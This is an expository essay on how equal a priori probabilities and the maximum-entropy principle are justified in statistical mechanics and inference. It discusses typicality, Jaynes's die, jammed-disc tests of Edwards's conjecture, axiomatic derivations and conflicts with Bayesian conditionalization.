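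Igelspacher, Tumulka and Vogel (2026), in *Grand-Canonical Typicality*, deny that the uniform measure is an assumption. They define thermal equilibrium as behaving like the overwhelming majority of microstates with the same energy, so the measure is part of the definition and "has nothing to do with anybody's knowledge". This answers the charge that typicality is really an appeal to ignorance, but it doesn't establish that a given system is in equilibrium in this sense. To show that systems reach equilibrium, Igelspacher and colleagues rely on the eigenstate thermalization hypothesis, which roughly requires every state of definite energy to match thermal equilibrium in any small region. If this condition holds, every starting wave function in the energy band leads to equilibrium in such a region at most later times. The case for typicality, like the case for ergodicity, then depends on a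 fact about the dynamics.

### Indifference

Some physicists still combine a claim about systems with a claim about knowledge, as Tolman did. *The Maximal Entanglement Limit in Statistical and High Energy Physics* (2026) describes the postulate as the idea that a system explores all its allowed microstates with equal weight, "reflecting maximal ignorance about microstructure".

In *Contemporary Approaches to Statistical Mechanical Probabilities*, Meacham examines the view that these probabilities are only credences. On this view, the probability that milk will spread through a cup of coffee is how confident a rational person should be that it will, if they know only the laws of nature, the system's fixed features and its present macrostate. A principle of indifference makes this credence proportional to volume in phase space.

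Nobody has found a widely accepted justification for a principle of indifference, and philosophers have criticised various versions as ambiguous, inconsistent or question-begging. Baldovin and colleagues ask which variables the distribution should be uniform in, since a change of variables can make a uniform distribution uneven. Meacham argues that a leading rival view has a similar problem with justification. Its supporters take the probabilities to be part of the simplest and most informative summary of what happens in the world, and hold that people should match their credences to known chances. That rule, which David Lewis called the Principal Principle, also lacks an accepted justification. But Meacham notes that philosophers increasingly agree on how to formulate Lewis's principle, while they don't agree on how to formulate indifference.

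The other standing objection is that ignorance can't explain why the milk spreads. Textbooks say mixing is overwhelmingly likely because almost all microstates compatible with freshly poured milk develop into evenly mixed ones. But if "likely" only describes what a person ought to believe, it is hard to see how this explains anything about the cup, because the milk would spread whatever anyone believed. Igelspacher and colleagues make the same complaint about stars, which formed before anyone existed to be ignorant of their microstates.

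A defender of the indifference view can answer that the probability depends on facts about the world, such as the laws and the macrostate. Meacham responds by including those facts in the question. Given the laws, and given that someone has just poured milk into the coffee, why did the milk spread? The defender can add only that a rational person would expect it to, which is a norm of belief rather than a fact about the cup.

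Others accept that the probabilities explain nothing. On their view, the milk spread because of the initial state of its molecules and the laws of motion. Meacham objects that this view would also rule out the usual explanation of photosynthesis, which relies on chemical processes that are themselves only overwhelmingly probable. It would also leave unexplained why scientists accepted statistical mechanics in the late nineteenth century. They already knew that gases spread, and the new theory appealed to them because it seemed to explain why. Meacham considers the objection a severe challenge but doesn't reach a verdict, because philosophers have done little work on explanations of this kind.

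The objection is weaker against someone who only wants to know what to expect. In *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026), choosing the least committal distribution is a principle for reasoning from limited information, while the equilibrium distribution follows from physical laws. The connection between them is that their formulas coincide.

### Predictive success

Most physicists use the postulate without settling these questions. Baldovin and colleagues observe that the standard methods are widely accepted because they describe the physical world well, and that people seldom ask why they do. In one striking success, Einstein used the molecular theory of heat to predict the random motion of small particles suspended in a liquid, and Jean Perrin used measurements of that motion to estimate the number of atoms in a given volume.

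Such successes support the predictions about macrostates more strongly than they support equal probabilities for microstates. For example, a distribution could assign equal probability to every arrangement with an odd number of molecules in the left half of the box, and zero to the rest. It would rule out half of all the arrangements, yet for 10,000 molecules it would still predict about half on each side. An ordinary density measurement couldn't distinguish it from the uniform distribution.

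The same probabilities can also lead to wrong conclusions about the past. The postulate strictly covers only equilibrium, but explanations like the one about milk extend it to systems still approaching it. Suppose a cup of hot water contains a half-melted ice cube. Most of the microstates that fit this description lead to lukewarm water without ice five minutes later, which is correct. Because the laws of motion work equally well in reverse, most of them also came from lukewarm water without ice five minutes earlier, which is absurd. The usual remedy is to add the Past Hypothesis that the universe began in a special state of low entropy. Meacham points out that equal probabilities would make this hypothesis almost certainly false, so its supporters have to give it a special status, such as that of a law.

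### A direct test with jammed discs

In the late 1980s the physicist Sam Edwards proposed a version of the postulate for powders and other collections of grains. He and his co-author Oakeshott assumed that, for a fixed number of grains in a fixed volume, every stable packing is equally likely, even though an undisturbed pile stays in a single packing. For years researchers could test this directly only in simplified models or with very few particles. *Edwards Statistical Mechanics for Jammed Granular Matter* (2016) reports that in some of the first direct tests, with up to 14 particles, some packings occurred far more often than others.

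Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture*, simulated 64 frictionless discs of slightly different sizes, each with a hard core and a soft shell. They started from a fluid of hard discs in random positions, inflated the shells all at once to reach a chosen density, and let the discs push one another apart until the energy reached a local minimum. Each minimum with enough contacts to make it rigid counts as a jammed packing. The many starting arrangements that lead to the same packing form its basin of attraction. The probability of producing a packing this way is proportional to the volume of its basin, so the packings are equally probable only if their basins have equal volumes.

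There are far too many packings to list, so the team sampled between about 365 and 770 packings at each of eight densities, calculated the volume of each packing's basin, and corrected for the procedure finding large basins more often. Dividing the total volume by the average basin volume gave W, the number of packings. They could then compare log W with the entropy of the packings that the procedure produces, since the two are equal only if all the packings have the same probability.

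The discs covered between 82.8% and 86% of the area. At the higher densities the entropy was below log W, and packings under greater pressure tended to have smaller basins and therefore lower probabilities. The gap narrowed as the density fell, and the trend suggested it would close at about 82%, just below the sampled range. For larger systems the team couldn't calculate basin volumes at several densities, so they used pressure fluctuations as an indirect sign, with up to 128 discs. Extrapolating to an infinitely large system, they found equal probability at 84.1%, give or take 0.3 points, which matches the density at which the discs stop being jammed, within the margin of error.

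Edwards's assumption therefore seems to hold at one density and fail above it, at least for frictionless soft discs in two dimensions. Martiniani and colleagues could not say whether the same is true in three dimensions. The method of making the packings also matters. *Edwards Statistical Mechanics for Jammed Granular Matter* describes another algorithm that produces packings that would be very rare if all were equally probable. Even in the successful test, equally probable starting positions for the discs led to equally probable packings only where the basins had equal volumes.

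### What each argument needs

The arguments depend on different facts about a system:

- Ergodicity requires motion that preserves volume and can carry the system from almost any part of its accessible space to any other. Observations must also last long enough for averages to settle, which is easier if the measured quantity is nearly the same in most microstates.
- Typicality requires a justified measure, a property that fails for only a tiny share of microstates, and a process that doesn't strongly favour the exceptions.
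- Indifference requires a full list of the possibilities, a way to compare their sizes, and no evidence that favours some over others. It requires no knowledge of the process that produces the states.
- Predictive success requires a record of correct predictions about systems of the same kind, including some that would have failed if the probabilities had been very unequal.
- A direct test requires a known procedure for producing states and a way to estimate how often it produces each one.

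## How the maximum-entropy principle assigns probabilities

The principle of indifference applies when someone has no evidence favouring one possibility over another. The principle of maximum entropy, or MaxEnt, also applies when they know something about the possibilities, such as an average, but not enough to calculate a probability for each. It selects the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that agree with what they know. The American physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the rule in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957) and called the result the "least biased estimate possible on the given information".

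### The procedure

To use MaxEnt, a person lists the possibilities and writes what they know as constraints, meaning equations or inequalities that the probabilities must satisfy. They then find the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints, and read off the probabilities. MIT's *Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a set of course notes from 2003, has an example about a restaurant chain that sells a burger meal for $1, a chicken meal for $2 and a fish meal for $3. An analyst finds that customers pay $1.75 on average but forgets to record what they order. The constraints are

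p(burger) + p(chicken) + p(fish) = 1

1 × p(burger) + 2 × p(chicken) + 3 × p(fish) = 1.75.

Many distributions satisfy both equations. If nobody orders fish, the orders are 25% burgers and 75% chicken, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. If nobody orders chicken, they are 62.5% burgers and 37.5% fish, with an entropy of 0.95 bits. The entropy peaks between these extremes, at 1.52 bits, when the orders are 46.6% burgers, 31.8% chicken and 21.6% fish. This answer is preferable because the others add a claim, such as "nobody orders fish", for which the analyst has no evidence.

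Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, requires any knowledge used as a constraint to be "testable", meaning that there is a procedure for deciding whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "There is at least a 90% probability that the quantity exceeds 10" is testable. The news that a shrewd colleague was pleased to hear that the quantity might exceed 100 may well be relevant, but it is not testable. "The program returns 'yes' at age 30" is testable, but "the programmer is careful" is not until someone turns it into a statement about probabilities. Redundant constraints don't change the resulting distribution, and if the constraints contradict one another, no distribution satisfies them all.

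### Why ignorance gives equal probabilities

Suppose there are n possibilities and the only constraint is that their probabilities sum to 1. The proof that MaxEnt makes them equal relies on the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Take the entropy H, subtract ln n, and apply this fact to each term:

H − ln n = Σ pᵢ ln(1/npᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(1/npᵢ − 1) = Σ (1/n − pᵢ) = 1 − 1 = 0.

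So the entropy cannot exceed ln n, and it reaches ln n only if 1/npᵢ = 1 for every possibility, which means that each pᵢ is 1/n. (A possibility with zero probability adds nothing to H, and leaving it out of the sums makes the final total negative.)

The same proof works when the evidence only rules possibilities out. If the cinema's tester knows only that the program passes at age 30, four programs remain and MaxEnt gives each a probability of 1/4. The principle could support an equiprobable prior over programs that pass a set of tests in the same way.

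### Jaynes's die

In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, Jaynes posed a problem whose answer is not a uniform distribution. Someone has thrown a die a very large number of times, and the average was 4.5, not the 3.5 expected of a fair die. What probability should we give each face on the next throw?

We can find the pattern by moving small amounts of probability around. Take 2ε from face 2 and give ε each to faces 1 and 3. The average stays the same, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2, and for small ε the entropy changes by about

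ε ln(p₂²/p₁p₃).

This move raises the entropy if p₂² is larger than p₁p₃, and the opposite move raises it if p₂² is smaller. At the maximum, neither move can raise the entropy, so p₂² = p₁p₃, or p₂/p₁ = p₃/p₂. The same argument applies to any three neighbouring faces, so the ratio between each face's probability and the previous one's must be constant. An average of 4.5 requires a ratio of about 1.45, and the six probabilities are then 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

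The general method uses Lagrange multipliers, which turn a problem with constraints into one without them. Let fᵢ be the value of some quantity for possibility i, such as a price, a number of spots or an energy, and let F be its known average. Subtract each constraint from the entropy, multiplied by an unknown number:

L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) − λ(Σ pᵢfᵢ − F).

At the maximum, a small change in any one pᵢ leaves L unchanged to first order. Setting the slope to zero gives

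−ln pᵢ − 1 − α − λfᵢ = 0, and therefore pᵢ = e^(−λfᵢ)/Z,

where Z = Σ e^(−λfᵢ) makes the probabilities sum to 1, and λ takes whatever value produces the average F. For the die, λ is about −0.37. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) points out that this solution is the only maximum, because entropy is a strictly concave function of the probabilities, like a dome with a single highest point. Each further known average adds a similar term to the exponent.

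If the average had been 3.5, λ would be zero and MaxEnt would give every face 1/6, because the uniform distribution has that average. MaxEnt yields equal probabilities only when the uniform distribution satisfies the constraints.

Suppose a second person also knows that half of the throws were sixes. The other throws must then have averaged 3, which is the average expected if faces one to five are equally probable. This person therefore assigns a probability of 1/2 to a six and 1/10 to each other face. Both people have followed the same rule, but they disagree about the next throw because they know different things.

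### Other answers from the same throws

Jaynes treated the average of 4.5 as a constraint on credences about the next throw. *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) instead considers credences about the die itself. The die has some unknown chance of landing on each face, and a person who starts with no information spreads their credence evenly over all possible sets of six chances. They could then apply MaxEnt to these credences, requiring an expected average of 4.5. Or they could use conditionalization, ruling out every set of chances that wouldn't give a long-run average of 4.5. These two methods and Jaynes's give similar but not identical results.

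| Face | Jaynes's solution | MaxEnt applied to chances | Conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.218 | 0.262 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.380 | 0.342 |

For an average of 3.5, conditionalization doesn't even give equal probabilities. Faces 3 and 4 get 0.193 each, 2 and 5 get 0.166, and 1 and 6 get 0.141. Roughly, this is because a die that averages 3.5 could land on 3 as often as five times in six, with sixes making up the rest, but on 1 at most half the time.

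The methods that use chances also show how uncertain the estimates are. In both, the standard deviation for the chance of a six is about 0.2, so van Enk sees little point in arguing over whether 0.347 or 0.380 is more reasonable. The uncertainty matters more for bets on several throws. Squaring 0.342 gives a probability of 0.117 for two sixes in a row, but conditionalization gives about 0.155, because a first six is evidence that the die favours sixes. Jaynes acknowledged that his solution gives no answer for two throws.

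### Counting sequences

Jaynes also connected MaxEnt with frequencies. If M throws include m₁ ones, m₂ twos and so on, the number of sequences with those totals is

W = M!/(m₁! m₂! … m₆!).

As M grows, (ln W)/M approaches the entropy of the observed frequencies. The MaxEnt distribution is therefore the set of frequencies produced by the largest number of sequences that satisfy the constraints. For 1,000 throws that average 4.5, about 10^50 times as many sequences have Jaynes's frequencies as have sixes on half the throws and each other face on a tenth.

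Jaynes concluded that the MaxEnt frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely ones, provided the calculation includes every constraint that operates in the experiment. But frequencies produced by more sequences are more probable only if the sequences are about equally probable, so the argument depends on an equiprobable prior over sequences. A die weighted to land on six half the time will keep doing so despite the 10^50 to 1 disadvantage. Jaynes replied that the weighting is a missing constraint, which we would discover from a persistent mismatch between the predicted and observed frequencies.

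Niven (2007), in *Origins of the Combinatorial Basis of Entropy*, derives the entropy formula from combinatorial counting. Counting the ways to place a large number of distinguishable objects in several boxes gives the familiar −Σ p log p. The formula changes if the objects are indistinguishable, because they must be counted differently, or if there are only a few of them. On this approach, one has to choose a way of counting before maximising entropy.

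### Statistical mechanics as inference

Jaynes used MaxEnt to reinterpret statistical mechanics. The distributions that physicists had derived from assumptions about gases became statements of what a person should believe, given a few measurements. Zhang (2026), in *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle*, sets out the derivations:

- If we know the exact energy, volume and number of particles, MaxEnt gives a uniform distribution over the states with that energy. This is the microcanonical distribution of the postulate.
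- If we know only the average energy, along with the volume and number of particles, it gives probabilities proportional to e^(−λE), where E is the energy of a state. This is the Boltzmann distribution, with λ equal to 1/kT.
- If we know only the averages of both the energy and the number of particles, it gives the grand canonical distribution, which physicists use for systems that exchange particles with their surroundings.

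Gibbs had done much of the mathematics in 1902. According to Jaynes, Gibbs chose the canonical distribution because it gives the lowest average logarithm of the probability for a fixed average energy, which is the same as the highest entropy. But Gibbs didn't clearly explain why anyone should minimise that average. Jaynes found a reason in Claude Shannon's 1940s work on communication, which treated entropy as a measure of missing information.

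In the 1957 paper, Jaynes argued that statistical mechanics didn't need extra physical assumptions such as ergodicity or equal a priori probabilities. Its only physical part was a correct list of a system's states and their properties, and the rest was inference. On this view, the usual rules would give the best available estimates "whether or not the results agree with experiment".

On this view, a failed prediction means that a constraint was missing. Jaynes compared Gibbs, whose theory gave the wrong heat capacities, to someone who knows only some of the constraints on a random experiment. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels. Jaynes wrote that MaxEnt is "most useful to us in just those cases where it fails". The failures help physicists find new laws, but if no failure can count against the rule, the rule alone gives us no reason to expect its predictions to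 come true.

Jaynes explained why predictions for gases are much more reliable than those for dice. A gas has so many microstates that the MaxEnt distribution for a quantity such as pressure is typically only about one part in 10^12 wide. In a smaller problem, about where an impurity atom sits in a crystal, Jaynes used a weak constraint to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1 and got 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

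If probabilities describe knowledge, entropy does too, and two people can assign different entropies to the same gas. Zhang imagines a box with a wall down the middle and N molecules of the same gas on each side, treated as distinguishable. Someone who doesn't know which molecules are on which side has to allow for every way of dividing them, which adds about 2Nk ln 2 to the entropy. Removing the wall doesn't change the entropy for this person, but it raises the entropy by 2Nk ln 2 for someone who knew the division. Zhang argues that the extra knowledge has physical consequences, because someone who has it could in principle extract work from the gas with a membrane that lets through only the molecules from one side.

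### Continuous quantities need a reference measure

So far the possibilities have formed a list. For a continuous quantity, the obvious substitute for the entropy formula is −∫ p ln p dx, whose value depends on which variable we choose. Suppose a 2-kilogram trolley is moving at an unknown speed of up to 2 metres per second. Its kinetic energy in joules is the square of its speed, so at most 4. We can calculate the entropy of two distributions using either speed or energy as the variable.

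| Distribution | Entropy calculated from speed | Entropy calculated from energy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in speed | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| Uniform in energy | 0.50 | 1.39 |

Someone who works with speed will find that the distribution uniform in speed has more entropy, and someone who works with energy will find the opposite. They will also disagree about the trolley. The first distribution gives a probability of 1/2 that it is moving at less than 1 metre per second, and the other gives 1/4. (Bertrand's paradox, about lines drawn at random across a circle, involves the same difficulty.)

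Jaynes fixed the formula by treating the continuous range as the limit of a list of points packed ever more closely together. The result is the relative entropy,

H = −∫ p(x) ln[p(x)/m(x)] dx,

where m, the reference measure, is proportional to the density of the points. If we switch from speed to energy, p and m change by the same factor at every point, so their ratio and the entropy stay the same. The two people now get the same answer if they start with the same m.

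But m then determines the answer. Scale m so that its total is 1, and assume that we know only the range of x. The inequality from the earlier proof gives

−∫ p ln(p/m) dx = ∫ p ln(m/p) dx ≤ ∫ p(m/p − 1) dx = ∫ m dx − ∫ p dx = 0.

The entropy reaches its maximum of zero only when p equals m, so MaxEnt returns the reference measure it started with. If we also know the average of some quantity f, the answer is m(x)e^(−λf(x))/Z, which still depends on m. Jaynes accepted that m amounts to the prior for "complete ignorance" and that MaxEnt cannot supply it. He proposed finding m from the changes, such as a change of units, that should leave the problem the same.

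A list of possibilities also needs a reference measure, which is easy to overlook because the usual formula weights every item equally. Niven notes that relative entropy allows unequal weights. If the cinema's second tester uses their skewed prior as the weights, MaxEnt returns that prior. Once the test at age 30 excludes four programs, MaxEnt returns the same credences as conditionalization. Both testers have maximised entropy, so the principle gives no reason to prefer one tester's prior over the other's.

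For a gas, Jaynes's derivation of the microcanonical distribution uses volume in positions and momenta as m, the same weighting as the postulate. One reason for this choice is Liouville's theorem, which implies that the entropy of a distribution, defined with this m, stays constant as the molecules move. Van Enk's reason is that quantum mechanics fixes how to count the states. Jaynes could drop the postulate as a separate assumption only because the list of states already included the postulate's weighting.

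### A hypothesis and a rule

For the three oscillators that share three units of energy, MaxEnt gives the same answer as the postulate if we know the total. Oscillator A then holds 0, 1, 2 or 3 units with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If we know only that A holds at most three units and has one on average, MaxEnt gives about 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. With 1,000 oscillators sharing 1,000 units, the two sets of probabilities are almost the same.

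The postulate and MaxEnt make different claims even when they assign the same probabilities. The postulate is a hypothesis about how isolated systems in equilibrium behave, while MaxEnt is a rule about what to believe. If A were disconnected from the other oscillators, its energy would never change, and repeated measurements could show that the postulate's probabilities were wrong for this system. Someone who used MaxEnt without knowing that A was disconnected would still have followed the rule correctly, and would add a constraint after finding out.

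van Enk lists physical facts that make MaxEnt work in statistical mechanics and have no counterpart in the die problem. Energy is conserved, so a measurement of it stays relevant. If we measured the sum of the fourth powers of the molecules' momenta instead, the value would be out of date after a single collision. A small system can also exchange energy with a large reservoir, which tells physicists when to use the Boltzmann distribution. These facts concern equilibrium, and *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* finds no indication that the link between MaxEnt and physical entropy holds away from it.

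MaxEnt can assign equal credences to outcomes that are not equally likely to occur. In simulations by Martiniani and colleagues, for example, the procedure for packing discs was more likely to produce some packings than others at high densities. Someone who knew only the list of possible packings could still follow MaxEnt and give them all the same credence.

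## Arguments for and against maximum entropy as a rule of belief

The usual motive for maximising entropy is caution. *Why maximize entropy?*, a note on Dartmouth's mathematics website, describes it as the wish to draw only the conclusions that the evidence forces on us. This motive doesn't show that entropy is the right measure of caution, and another measure could lead to different probabilities. Even a sound defence of maximum entropy may not justify treating the programs that pass a test suite as equiprobable, because the defence might depend on equal weights that someone had already assumed.

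### Counting arrangements

Graham Wallis suggested a simple derivation in 1962, which Jaynes (1996) calls the Wallis derivation in *Probability Theory*. Suppose the restaurant analyst divides the total probability into 1,000 tokens worth 0.001 each and, blindfolded, throws them into three equal-sized boxes labelled burger, chicken and fish. If the result doesn't match the average price of $1.75, the analyst empties the boxes and starts again. The formula that counts sequences of die throws also counts the ways to throw the tokens, so with many tokens the split that can arise in the most ways has the greatest entropy. The first result that matches the price is therefore most likely to be close to the MaxEnt answer of 46.6% burgers, 31.8% chicken and 21.6% fish. That answer can arise in more than 10^200 times as many ways as 25% burgers and 75% chicken, which has the same average price.

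The derivation assumes that the boxes are the same size. If the burger box were twice as wide as each of the others, the most likely result would be 50% burgers, 25% chicken and 25% fish, which also averages $1.75. With no constraint on the average, the tokens spread evenly only because the boxes are equal. The derivation shows how to combine equal starting weights with a known average, but it doesn't justify the equal weights.

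Jaynes's concentration theorem makes the count of die sequences more precise. Of all the sequences of 1,000 die throws that average 4.5, about 95% have an entropy within 0.005 nats of the maximum of 1.614. (A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) The theorem also implies that about 95% of these sequences contain between 327 and 368 sixes, or 32.7% to 36.8% of the throws, which is close to the 34.7% that Jaynes calculated.

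Earlier proofs of the theorem mostly covered the limit as the number of throws grows, and they required the average to be exact. Oikonomou and Grünwald (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, prove versions for a definite number of outcomes and an approximate average. They stress that they are "simply counting all the possibilities" and that nothing in the count is random. For example, there are 243 ways to put five balls into three bins, and 150 of them leave no bin empty. These counts are the same however anyone fills the bins. To predict from them that no bin will be empty, one must also assume that the 243 ways are about equally probable.

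*Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell* writes the probability of a set of frequencies as the number of sequences with those frequencies times the probability of each such sequence. For the die weighted to land on six half the time, Jaynes's frequencies have a 10^50 to 1 advantage in the number of sequences, but each sequence with the die's own frequencies is about 10^107 times as probable as each sequence with Jaynes's. The die's own frequencies are therefore about 10^56 times as probable overall.

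Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, notes that the theorem also holds for an unequal prior over the outcomes. The frequencies then concentrate around the distribution that, among those satisfying the constraint, has the greatest entropy relative to that prior. Someone who starts with the weighted die's probabilities can therefore use the same theorem to defend them.

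Equal weights for all sequences also make it impossible to learn from past throws. They imply that the throws are independent, so even if the first 1,000 average 4.5, each face still has a probability of 1/6 on the next throw. A theorem by Jan van Campenhout and Thomas Cover, which Grünwald extends, confirms that the 0.347 probability of a six applies to a throw picked at random from the 1,000. The analyst could use this reasoning to guess what last month's customers ordered, but would need some other reason to expect the same orders next month.

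### Consistency requirements

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson listed requirements that any consistent method of inference should meet and argued that only MaxEnt meets them all. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, give the list in five parts:

- The method gives a single answer.
- Rearranging the possibilities makes no difference.
- Information about one group of possibilities can be applied to that group alone or to the whole distribution, with the same result.
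- Information about two independent systems can be applied to each system alone or to both together, with the same result.
- If there is no information, the answer is the uniform distribution.

The last requirement restates the principle of indifference, but the first two would lead to equal probabilities even without it. Suppose that, with no information about orders, some method gave burgers 1/2 and fish 1/4. If we swap the names "burger" and "fish", we still know nothing about either, so the method must again give 1/2 to whatever is called "burger". That is now the fish, which had 1/4 before, yet renaming a meal should not change its probability. Only equal probabilities avoid this contradiction.

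In 1990, Jeffrey Paris and Alena Vencovská derived MaxEnt from a different list of common-sense principles, which also includes one about renaming. Paris argued in *Common sense and maximum entropy* (1998) that a single principle is enough, though only "within the rather narrow context" of that work.

*Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) derives its results with and without the renaming requirement. Without it, the other requirements lead to a method that stays as close as possible to a reference measure, which may be uneven. Adding it forces the reference measure to be uniform. In the paper's example, we know only that five people are on a floor with four rooms, so indifference to the rooms' names gives each room an expected 1.25 people.

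Few people would accept that answer if one room were a canteen and the others were cupboards. Renaming is harmless only when the names carry no information, and names in software usually carry some. The cinema's requirement says "18 or over", so a tester has some reason to expect `age >= 18` more often than `age > 17`. A defender of MaxEnt can reply that the tester should add this knowledge as a constraint. But Jaynes accepted only testable constraints, and the tester may not be able to say how much more often to expect `age >= 18`.

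Another dispute is about whether the requirements single out the usual entropy at all. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, examines the claim that they do. According to Jizba and Korbel, Uffink proved that a method meets Shore and Johnson's requirements if and only if it maximises

U = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

for some positive number q. As q approaches 1, this becomes equivalent to maximising the usual entropy. Other values give different answers. For a die that averages 4.5, q = 2 gives a six a probability of 0.310 instead of 0.347, and a one 0.024 instead of 0.054. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, a 2026 review, also reports that the original requirements allow this whole family.

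Jizba and Korbel trace the disagreement to the requirement about independent systems. Suppose a tester has a credence of 0.7 that each of two programs is sound and knows nothing about any connection between them. The usual entropy gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for both being sound, while q = 2 gives 0.45. Both methods leave the credence in each program at 0.7, so both meet the requirement as stated. To single out the usual entropy, Shore and Johnson had to assume that the joint probabilities are products. Jizba and Korbel object that having no information about an interaction is different from knowing there is none. Trésor and colleagues instead reach the usual entropy by adding a requirement. Under it, if a landlord learns the total rent for a floor and, separately, how it divides between the rooms, correcting the total should not change the division.

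If the evidence only rules possibilities out, every method in Uffink's family still makes the rest equiprobable. But the assumption about independent systems greatly affects predictions about many programs. In the cinema chain example, 1,000 programs pass at age 30. If the tester's only other information is that each has a probability of 1/2 of being sound, the usual MaxEnt treats the programs as independent. The tester should then be 99.8% sure that between 450 and 550 are faulty, despite having no evidence that the suppliers didn't all copy the same line.

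### Protection against the worst case

A different defence treats the choice of probabilities as a game. A forecaster announces a probability for each of n outcomes and then receives a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability announced for the outcome that occurs. If the forecaster announces 1/n for every outcome, the penalty is always log n. Any other forecast gives at least one outcome less than 1/n, because the probabilities sum to 1, and if that outcome occurs the penalty is greater than log n. The uniform forecast therefore has the smallest worst-case penalty.

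In the cinema example, four programs remain after the test at age 30, so the tester with equal credences loses 2 bits whichever one the programmer wrote. The tester with the skewed prior loses 0.9 bits if it was `age >= 18` but 3.9 bits if it was `age >= 17`. If nine programmers in ten write `age >= 18`, the second tester's average loss is at most 1.2 bits, which is better than the first tester's 2. The proof uses no information about programmers and would be just as valid if they all wrote `age >= 18`, so it gives a reason for caution but no evidence about how often each program occurs.

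Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, credit this defence to a 1979 paper by Flemming Topsøe and explain how it works with constraints. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the average price of a meal is $1.75. The MaxEnt forecast's penalty is about 1.10 bits for a burger, 1.65 for chicken and 2.21 for fish. Because the penalty rises by the same amount with each extra dollar in a meal's price, its expected value depends only on the average price. It is 1.52 bits whether nobody orders fish, nobody orders chicken or customers order all three. Every other forecast has a higher expected penalty for at least one distribution with that average. For example, a forecaster who announced that nobody orders fish would face an infinite penalty if someone ordered it.

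Over a long series of outcomes, MaxEnt also gives the best worst-case penalty per outcome. Grünwald found that it is still best for the total penalty when one or two averages are known, but that other forecasts can consistently beat it when more than three are known.

The argument also depends on the penalty. A logarithmic penalty suits data compression, where −log₂ q is roughly the number of bits needed to record an outcome, and some kinds of gambling, but it doesn't suit a manager deciding whether to release a program. If releasing a faulty program would cost $100,000 and holding a program back would cost $1,000, the manager can minimise the worst-case cost by holding it back, without giving the possible programs equal credence. Grünwald and Dawid construct a separate version of entropy for each kind of penalty. They neither advocate nor criticise MaxEnt, and they warn that worst-case rules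 have their own problems.

### Conflicts with Bayesian updating

MaxEnt agrees with conditionalization when the evidence only excludes possibilities. *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (2011) derives this by keeping the new credences as close as possible, in relative entropy, to the old ones. The ratio of new to old credence must then be the same for every remaining possibility, as conditionalization requires. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proved in 1986 that MaxEnt matches conditionalization from a uniform prior for constraints of this kind, but not for constraints in general. A tester who uses only passed tests therefore faces no conflict between the two rules, but the agreement depends on a uniform prior over programs, which the tests do not supply.

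Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony identified a conflict in 1971 that arises when the evidence is an average. Before learning the average price, the restaurant analyst uses MaxEnt and gives each meal a probability of 1/3. After learning it, the analyst gives the meals probabilities in the proportions 1/r : 1 : r for some r. Chicken then has a probability of

1/(1 + r + 1/r).

Since r + 1/r is never less than 2, chicken has a probability of 1/3 only if r = 1, when the average is exactly $2. For any other average its probability is lower. For example, it is 0.318 when the average is either $1.75 or $2.25.

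By the rules of probability, the analyst's present credence in chicken must equal the mean of the credences they might have after learning the average price, weighted by how probable they consider each outcome. If none of those credences is above 1/3, their mean can be 1/3 only if the analyst is already certain that the average price is $2. That certainty contradicts the assumption that the analyst knows nothing about the price.

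Defenders of MaxEnt reply that "the average is $1.75" is a condition on the analyst's credences, not an event that already had a probability, so the rule about weighted means doesn't apply. The reply is less convincing when the average comes from a sample, because observing a sample is an event. If every sequence of 1,000 die throws is equally probable, the probability of an average of 4.5 or more is less than one in 10^78. Most people who saw an average of 4.5 would decide that the die was loaded and stop treating the sequences as equally probable, but the concentration argument needs that assumption.

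It can also be unclear how long a constraint applies. Suppose we know that a die's long-run average is 3.5, so MaxEnt gives each face 1/6, and we then learn that the latest throw was odd. Conditionalization gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. If we instead apply MaxEnt again with both facts as constraints, the probabilities are 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466, because the average must still be 3.5. The second answer is clearly wrong, since learning that the throw was odd gives no reason to favour a five. A defender can say that the average described the die's throws in general and stopped being a constraint on this throw once we knew it was odd. That is sensible, but MaxEnt has no rule for when to drop a constraint, so we need some other understanding of the evidence to decide.

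Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, treats MaxEnt as an approximation to ordinary Bayesian models and prefers exchangeable ones, in which the order of a die's throws doesn't affect their probability. A person using such a model can be unsure how the die is weighted and learn from each throw, as in van Enk's treatment of the Brandeis die.

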